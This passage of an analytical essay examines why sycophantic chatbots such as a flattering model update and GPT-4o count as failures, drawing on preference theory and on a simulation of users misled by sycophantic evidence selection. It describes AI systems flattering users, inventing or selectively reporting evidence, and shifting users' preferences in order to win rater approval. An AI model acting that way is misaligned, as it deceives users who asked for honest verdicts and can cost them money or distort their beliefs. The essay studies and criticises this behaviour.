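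But she may choose "Friendly" without knowing that a warmer model may agree with her mistakes more often, because the label doesn't indicate this. She may also choose it during a lonely week and forget that she did. Many other users may never open the settings, and their continued use of the default would be the kind of passive choice that Beshears and colleagues consider a poor guide to people's interests.

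OpenAI could make the choice more informative by showing a user two equally warm replies to something she had written, one with an accurate verdict and one with inflated praise. If it told her which was which and she still asked for the inflated kind from then on, that would be much clearer evidence that she endorsed flattery. The controls OpenAI described in January cover tone, warmth and enthusiasm, but not whether praise is deserved, so even complete records of which settings people chose would not show how many wanted unearned praise.

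## Whether endorsed preferences explain why the flattery was a failure

Some users defended GPT-4o after months of experience, so reflection does not always turn people against a flattering chatbot. It might still have turned most of HH's users against HH, which would explain how a model they liked could be a failure. Set out in steps, the explanation is:

1. Users approved of HH's flattering replies when they read them.
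2. Those users would not have approved if they had known the relevant facts and thought the matter over.
3. When a user's momentary approval conflicts with the preference she would endorse on reflection, an assistant should serve the endorsed preference.
4. HH served momentary approval at the expense of endorsed preferences, so the update failed.

Each of the first three steps is open to dispute. Even if all three are true, they may not explain why the flattery was a failure. A reply that overpraises a restaurant plan may be bad simply because it is inaccurate. In that case, the owner would reject it on reflection because it was already bad.

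### What users approved of

Under Samuelson's theory, a shopper who takes bread when she could have had rice reveals that she prefers bread. Her choices only have to be consistent, which means she doesn't take rice on another day when she could have had bread.

Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, argued that observers can't interpret choices without knowing something about the chooser's reasons. In one of his examples, a dinner guest who likes apples takes one when there are two in the basket, but leaves the last one because she thinks it rude to take it. To an observer who didn't know her reasons, her preferences would seem inconsistent.

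Thumbs feedback has the same problem, since a user may click for reasons unrelated to flattery. The experiments with flattering chatbots are better evidence, because the researchers controlled how much the chatbot agreed. They support the first premise for many users but not for users in general, since nearly half of the participants in one experiment preferred a chatbot that didn't flatter them.

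It is also unclear what users thought they were approving. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) observe that paid raters comparing a model's responses are usually judging how good each response is of its kind, such as how helpful or truthful it is, rather than reporting what they themselves want. Users may do something similar, which would fit how participants in the experiments mistook flattery for an objective view.

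If so, many users already had the standard they would apply on reflection. They misapplied it because they didn't know the praise was unearned, not because they acted on impulse.

### What reflection would add

Philosophers describe reflection differently, and the differences affect whether HH's users would have rejected its praise. In 1971, Harry Frankfurt distinguished desires for things from desires about one's own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug, but he also wants his desire to abstain to determine what he does. When he takes the drug, he satisfies a desire he did not want to act on.

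This description would fit a user who enjoys flattery and wishes she didn't, but not the novelist who gets a compliment every Sunday. He wants praise, is content to be someone whom praise encourages, and believes he has earned it. His desires don't conflict, so Frankfurt's distinction doesn't identify his problem, which is that he doesn't know the praise is unearned.

Peter Railton's theory explains why the flattery was a failure. In 1986 he proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of that person would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

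An informed version of the novelist would know that the chatbot praises almost every manuscript. Since the novelist hopes to write a good book, his informed self would probably want him to seek criticism. But that advice depends on what the actual novelist is like. If he would give up writing at the first harsh word and be miserable, his informed self might want the compliments to continue, and might even want him to go on believing them.

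Economists have tried to find out what people would want using methods that don't rely on an imaginary adviser. Beshears and colleagues describe six, none of which they consider sufficient alone. Several would suit a chatbot. A company could make each new user choose between candid and encouraging feedback, with no default. It could give more weight to the choices of experienced users, or of people who know the subject and have no conflict of interest. It could also ask users directly what they want.

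OpenAI reported nothing like this for HH, so the claim that its users would have disapproved on reflection is a prediction. A brief explanation of flattery would not have been a good test of that prediction. Beshears and colleagues report that small amounts of education often leave choices unchanged. In one study, workers were passing up free money from their employer's matching contributions, and a two-page survey that taught them about the match did not lead them to join the savings plan. People who keep choosing a flattering chatbot after reading a warning may likewise not have absorbed the warning.

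The prediction is most plausible for someone who planned to act on the chatbot's answer. A woman about to put her savings into a restaurant would surely object if she learned that the chatbot would have praised any plan. The prediction is much less certain for someone who shared a limerick to pass the time.

### Whether there is a preference to find

Some critics doubt that correcting people's errors would reveal a definite preference. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise economists who treat departures from rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen had they reasoned correctly. They argue that this approach pictures a person as an inner rational agent trapped in an outer psychological shell, which they consider wrong as both psychology and philosophy. The same objection seems to apply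 to the far-sighted system 2 in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

A woman might want encouragement on Sunday evenings and blunt criticism on Monday mornings without making any mistake about the facts or in her reasoning at either time. An economist who calls one of these her true preference and the other an error has to explain which is which, and there may be nothing in her mind that settles it.

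A later paper, *The econ within or the econ above*, defends the correction of preferences by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Broadly, procedural rationality concerns how a person reasons, and structural rationality concerns whether her attitudes fit together. We can judge a preference by its fit with a person's other attitudes without supposing that a flawless reasoner is hidden inside her. But coherence alone would not help the novelist, because his attitudes fit together well around a false belief.

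A simpler reply is enough for him, because showing that his approval was mistaken only requires correcting his belief that the chatbot praises selectively. His other preferences don't have to be complete and consistent. The objection by Infante and colleagues is therefore stronger against the claim that every user has an endorsed preference about tone than against the claim that many would reject praise they had misunderstood.

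David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised a different problem in the mid-1990s. To advise someone about her whole life, a fully informed adviser would have to know what every life open to her would be like from the inside. Sobel argued that no one could know all this, partly because some lives can be experienced as they really are only by someone who hasn't known the alternatives. Rosati argued that an adviser who knew this much might be so different from the actual person that the adviser's views would have no obvious authority.

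A version of the novelist who had read ten thousand manuscripts might find all amateur fiction tedious and want the actual novelist to give up writing. The novelist could reasonably deny that this is his own considered view. Again, a more modest standard avoids the problem. One could tell him how often the chatbot praises manuscripts, show him a candid reply, and ask what he thinks.

But somebody has to decide which facts to tell him. If he also hears that most novels never find a publisher, he may decide that he might as well enjoy the compliments. If he hears instead that many successful authors rewrote their first books after harsh criticism, he may want the criticism. Both facts could be true and relevant, so whoever chooses which one he hears can influence what he endorses.

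### When the chatbot shapes the reflection

When a user reflects, she may rely on beliefs that the chatbot gave her. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models how this could happen to someone who reasons perfectly. The simulated user starts out 50% confident in a claim, such as that vaccines are safe, and updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

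In each round she states an opinion, choosing it with a probability equal to her confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. With probability π it responds sycophantically, reporting whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated and inventing evidence if necessary. Otherwise it responds impartially, picking one of the two pieces at random and reporting it accurately.

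If the user assumes that the chatbot is always impartial, each report multiplies the odds she gives the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes more than 99% confident in the falsehood after seeing twelve more reports for it than for the truth, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

The danger comes from a feedback loop. If π is 0.8, the first report favours the falsehood with probability

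0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.48.

If it does, her confidence in the falsehood rises to 60%, and the probability that the next report favours it becomes

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56.

With an impartial chatbot, the probability would stay at 0.4 whatever she believed. With the simulated sycophant, an early lean in either direction tends to grow, even though the chatbot isn't designed to convince her of anything in particular.

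Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. They also tried two remedies. In one, the chatbot could report only true evidence but still chose which evidence to report. In the other, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how often it was being sycophantic.

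| Chatbot | User | How often she became sure of the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| May invent evidence | Assumes it is impartial | Rose with sycophancy, from almost never to half of conversations |
| Reports only true evidence | Assumes it is impartial | Less often, but still rose with sycophancy, detectably from π = 0.1 |
| May invent evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | Far less often; above the impartial baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5, then declining as the sycophancy became obvious |
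| Reports only true evidence | Knows it may be sycophantic | Still rare, but rose with sycophancy, detectably from π = 0.2 |

A truthful chatbot can mislead users by selecting which evidence to show them. When the user states the falsehood, the chance that at least one of the two pieces of evidence supports it is 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, compared with 0.4 for a piece picked at random. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence, which would explain why the truthful sycophant misled informed users more often than the lying one did.

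The risk to informed users is small, however. If a user starts at even odds and understands how her source behaves, probability theory limits her chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood to 1 in 99, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers equally likely. The large effects in the model come from users who wrongly trust the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues point out that even a slight increase in risk can harm many people when a product has a billion users.

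They also treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist. That seems too strong, because that reasoner hears only from the chatbot, while a real person can ask a friend or look at her bank balance. Still, the model shows how a chatbot can distort the evidence a user reflects on, so more time with the same chatbot may not help. The user needs evidence from elsewhere to make her endorsement worth having.

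A chatbot can also change what a person wants, and better evidence may not reverse that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. He rates the first one he is shown at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. His ratings total +100 after three rounds, so a system that maximises their sum over three or more rounds will convert him, even though the original Bob would have objected.

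Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences an AI system should serve, including the initial ones, the final ones, and those the person would have had without the system. All eight fail in some cases. Serving final preferences lets the system change them freely. The usual way of training chatbots resembles this rule, because people judge a response after it has affected them. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a model can therefore gain from flattering its raters. The most cautious of their rules permits only actions that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system. In many cases, including Bob's, this rule permits no action.

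Suppose a user wants honest criticism at first, but after a year of praise finds criticism unkind. She would have rejected the flattery if she had reflected on it at the start, but she may sincerely endorse it if she reflects now. So the claim that users would disapprove on reflection is incomplete until one specifies when they reflect. This matters less for HH, which most people used for no more than five days, than for the versions of GPT-4o that people used for months.

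Preferences can also adapt to hardship. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* lists adaptive preferences among the reasons for not relying on what people choose, and Sen observed that people who have had few opportunities may reconcile themselves to deprivation. A woman who has never had an encouraging friend may decide, after careful thought, that a flattering chatbot is all the encouragement she can expect. Her endorsement reflects what her life has lacked as well as what she values, even though she is not mistaken about the chatbot.

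### Who decides what users would want

Even if users have endorsed preferences that differ from their momentary ones, an assistant might not be entitled to act on them. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for junk food. Later she tells it to forget those instructions and order her a burger. If the assistant refuses, it honours her considered plan but overrules an adult who is telling it what she wants.

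Alice at least made her own plan, but HH's users had not stated any considered view of flattery, so OpenAI's staff had to guess at one. Gabriel, in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, writes that anyone who wants AI to serve informed preferences must apply "a corrective lens" to the preferences they observe. A company could use that lens to present its own tastes as what its users really want. Users who disagreed could not disprove this by pointing to their choices, because the company would have already classed those choices as mistakes.

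Beshears and colleagues share the worry, although they believe people often choose badly. If they had to choose between government paternalism and consumer autonomy, they would take autonomy "without hesitation". They think institutions should act like doctors, who give advice that patients may ignore. They believe governments should offer such advice only when several ways of measuring people's real interests agree, and otherwise not intervene.

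For chatbots, this advice would support a candid default that users can switch off. When a user asks whether to invest her savings, the various measures would plausibly all show that she wants an accurate answer. They would probably differ on how warmly a chatbot should respond to a poem, so a company has a weaker case for deciding that for the user.

But a company that sells a chatbot can't entirely avoid choosing for its users, because the chatbot must behave in some way by default. When OpenAI launched HH based on its A/B tests, it was also deciding which of its users' preferences would count, and it chose the ones that were easiest to measure. An objection to paternalism is therefore a reason to give users more control, not to favour their clicks over their considered judgement.

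OpenAI also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money when people subscribe, and Beshears and colleagues would give most weight to experts who have none. This conflict mostly makes flattery more tempting. OpenAI acted against that interest when it accepted somewhat lower user satisfaction to reduce sycophancy in GPT-5, though it also had a reputation to protect and lawsuits to avoid.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a way to respect a user's reflection without doing it for her. When she faces a hard choice, a good assistant helps her make the most informed choice she can, rather than pretending to know which option is better or trying to optimise her life. By this standard, we can say that HH failed the restaurant owner without guessing what she would have decided. She needed to know the plan's weaknesses to make up her own mind, and the flattering reply left them out.

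### A user who asks for unearned praise

The restaurant owner is an easy case, because the reply she received was bad by almost any standard. A harder case is a retired teacher who writes a poem every evening and shows it to a chatbot. She has asked for candid assessments and compared them with a friend's opinion, and she agrees that the poems are mediocre. She knows that the chatbot will praise whatever she types if she asks it to. After thinking about it for a month, she still asks for lavish praise, because it makes her evenings more pleasant.

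The praise is sycophantic by the definition used here because the poems don't deserve it. The table compares the verdicts on her case and the restaurant owner's under four standards.

| Standard | The teacher, who requests praise she knows is unearned | The restaurant owner, who believes the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary approval | Acceptable, because she enjoys it | Acceptable, if she is pleased with the reply |
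| Endorsed preference | Acceptable, because she knows the facts and stands by her request | A failure, assuming she wanted to know whether the plan was sound |
| Welfare | Depends on the effects; her pleasure counts in favour, and any loss of friends or of interest in improving counts against | Probably a failure, because she may lose her savings |
| Honesty | Acceptable if the rule forbids only deception; a failure if it forbids all insincere statements | A failure under either rule |

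Endorsement, welfare and honesty all lead to the same verdict in the restaurant owner's case, so alarming outputs such as HH's can't show which standard explains the failure. The teacher's case partly separates these standards. Anyone who thinks the chatbot wrongs her by praising the poems must rely on something other than her endorsed preferences, such as a strict rule of sincerity or a view about how people ought to spend their evenings.

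Someone who cares only about deception can think the praise is harmless as easily as someone who cares only about endorsement, because the teacher's request changes what the praise means. She has in effect written a part for the chatbot, and an actor who tells another actor on stage that she is the finest poet in England has not lied to her.

Those two views lead to different conclusions if the case changes slightly. Suppose the teacher says, after equally careful thought, that she would be happier believing her poems were good. She asks the chatbot to persuade her of this gradually over the next year and never to admit that it is doing so. She has endorsed being deceived, so if her endorsement is what matters, the chatbot may deceive her. Many people would object, perhaps because they value truth for its own sake, or because she will be unable to reconsider the plan once it succeeds.

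Even the original arrangement might not last. Flattery can influence people who recognise it, so after a year of praise the teacher may start to believe it and send the poems to publishers. Her endorsement would then no longer cover the praise, because she gave it when she knew the praise meant nothing. Her reaction to an occasional candid assessment, from the friend or the chatbot, would show whether she still knew this.

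Some of the people who campaigned to keep GPT-4o may have resembled the teacher, but HH's test users probably didn't. They had not asked for unearned praise, and nobody had told them they were getting it.

### Whether reflection brings in a value of its own

Preferences alone cannot settle whether reflective preferences should count for more than momentary ones. A user asked which she wants to count may give one answer in the evening, when she wants comfort, and another in the morning. Gary Watson argued similarly against Frankfurt in 1975 that a desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it needs some other source of authority to overrule the rest.

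Carroll and colleagues reach much the same conclusion formally. Bob's two sets of preferences lead to opposite policies, and nothing in the mathematics identifies either policy as the right one. If readers feel sure that the original Bob should prevail, it is because the story is about conspiracy theories. If the same numbers described a man who dislikes classical music until a system plays him enough of it, many people would side with his later self.

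Defenders of endorsed preferences can reply that their view only corrects errors by the user's own standards. The restaurant owner asked for an assessment because she wanted to know whether her plan would work, and she liked the reply because she thought it told her. Once she learns that it didn't, she stops approving of it, without anyone having to persuade her to care about truth. Lonnie's case is similar, since he wanted the milk only in order to feel better.

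Critics can answer that this account of reflection assumes, without saying so, that truth is valuable. Reflection could mean thinking in a calm, generous or hopeful mood, but theories of endorsed preference require the person to be informed. This requirement suits someone who wants the facts, but not a man who uses a chatbot to keep up his spirits during a long illness and would rather not know the odds. If a company goes by what he would want after hearing them, it has decided that knowledge matters more than his peace of mind.

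Gabriel's work supports the critics. He argues that nobody can work out what AI ought to do just by studying what people choose or believe, because people can be mistaken. Correcting for missing information and poor reasoning doesn't remove the need for moral judgement either, because an informed person may still want something harmful.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue against treating preferences as fundamental. They think people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that the preferences a company collects are usually just information about what people care about. They argue that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their roles, which for a chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. On this view, HH failed because good assistants don't flatter people who need an honest opinion. Users would object to the flattery on reflection, which is evidence for this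 standard but not its basis.

This makes the value judgement explicit, but people disagree about what a good assistant is. Someone who wants an editor and someone who wants a cheerful companion will have different ideals. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake to negotiate the standards. OpenAI set its rules on flattery largely by itself, and users in its A/B tests could only react to the result.

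The charge of a hidden value is therefore fair when a user wants comfort, but weak when she has asked for a verdict. The restaurant owner herself wanted the truth, so her disapproval on reflection follows from what she asked for. We can explain the failure by the fact that the reply was presented as an answer to her question but didn't answer it. For the man who is ill, appealing to informed reflection would impose a value he may not share.

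Gabriel proposes looking for principles that people with different values could each accept for their own reasons and would still endorse after seeing them in practice. One modest rule that might qualify is that a chatbot should not give a false verdict to someone who has sincerely asked for a true one. This rule would benefit the restaurant owner and take nothing from the teacher or the man who is ill, since neither asked for a verdict.
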